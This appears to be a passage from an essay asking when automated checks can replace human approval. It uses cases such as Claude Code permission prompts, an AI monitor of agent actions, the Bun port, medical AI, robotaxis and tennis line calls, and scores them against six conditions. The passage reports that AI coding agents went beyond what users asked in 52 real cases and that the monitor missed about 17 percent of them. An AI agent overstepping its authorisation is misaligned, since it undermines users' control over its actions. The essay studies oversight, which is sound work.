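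Frequent requests can make approval nearly meaningless. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of its requests for permission. The company introduced a mode in which a second AI model judges the riskier actions, lets most of them through and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user asked for. In Anthropic's own tests, the checks wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent. Nobody measured how many of the 52 a tired programmer would have approved, so the tests don't show whether the checks catch more than human approval does.

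The 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, shows how far such delegation can go when the job suits it. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025. One engineer supervised the move of Bun's code from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. Unlike most work, a port starts with an old version that defines what the new one should do. The engineer can run both on the same inputs and investigate every difference, without reading all the code or deciding again what the program is for. This is much less demanding than approving each change, but it also preserves any old mistakes that match the tests' expected results.

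An insurer that made new claims software match its past denials would also preserve its past mistakes. If the software wrongly denied a patient three weeks of rehabilitation, restoring the previous version would be much easier than making up for the lost treatment.

### Conditions for replacing approval

These cases suggest six conditions that might make it reasonable to stop approving each decision. The first two are that people can agree on what counts as a right answer and that they soon learn about mistakes. The next two are that the harm is reversible and that somebody liable for it can afford to pay. The last two are that anyone affected can reach a person with the power to change the result and that the system has already worked outside tests. The entries in the table are judgments, and another reader could reasonably change several of them.

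| Case | Does a person approve each decision? | Clear standard | Quick feedback | Reversible harm | Solvent liable party | Route to a person | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine laboratory results | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diabetic retinopathy | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skin lesions in the NHS | Not at every hospital | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
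| Prescription renewals in Utah | Yes, so far | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driverless taxis | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Tennis line calls | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Baseball strike calls | Yes, subject to challenge | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI arbitrator | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| One pilot during the cruise | Two pilots still required | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No |
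| AI as an author | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| AI agents that write code | Less often with experience | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The best-supported explanation for why automated checks have replaced human approval in some places is that those decisions have a clear standard. Everyone agrees where a tennis court ends, and experts can usually agree whether an eye is diseased. Driving a taxi involves many judgments of courtesy and caution, but people can still count a driverless taxi's crashes. A clear standard isn't enough to make people give up human decisions, though, since baseball defines its strike zone exactly and has kept its umpires.

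Wherever automated checks have replaced human approval and a mistake could injure somebody, a solvent party is liable for mistakes. Tennis has no such party, but nobody needs compensation for an ordinary bad line call. Airlines and arbitration bodies can also pay for at least some of their mistakes, yet both have kept people in place. Liability may therefore be necessary for replacing human approval where a mistake can cause serious harm, but it isn't sufficient.

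The other conditions (feedback, reversibility and appeal) have clearer counterexamples. Eye and skin clinics may not learn of a missed diagnosis for a year or more, a driverless taxi can kill someone, and tennis players lost their right to challenge calls when the machine took over. These examples do not show that the conditions are unimportant, because something else may have made up for the missing one in each case, such as yearly screening for eye patients or the low stakes of a single point in tennis.

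A record of use best separates the two groups, but it probably explains the least about why they differ. A system can build a record only once somebody lets it operate, so the record is partly a result of replacing human approval. IDx-DR had been tested in a trial but had no record of unsupervised use when the FDA authorised it. If every institution waited for a record before giving up human approval, none would ever get one. Utah's phases are a sensible way around this problem, provided the state is willing to stop if the results are poor.

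Eleven cases are too few to prove that any of these conditions matters, especially since they were chosen for being well known. Six conditions, each met or unmet, can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations have no example. Anyone can also find a condition that fits after seeing the outcomes. Cruise would get nearly the same row as Waymo, yet Waymo expanded and Cruise closed, partly because of doubts about its honesty with regulators, for which the table has no column. Money and organised opposition, which the table also omits, may explain why it was easier for tennis to dismiss its line judges than it would be for airlines to remove a pilot.

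A proper test would start with every decision that the hospitals of one country, for example, had considered automating over ten years, including the projects they abandoned. Two researchers would separately score each decision on the six conditions before learning what happened to it, then check whether they agreed. They would also have to count the harm that followed, because an institution can have bad reasons for removing human approval or for keeping it.
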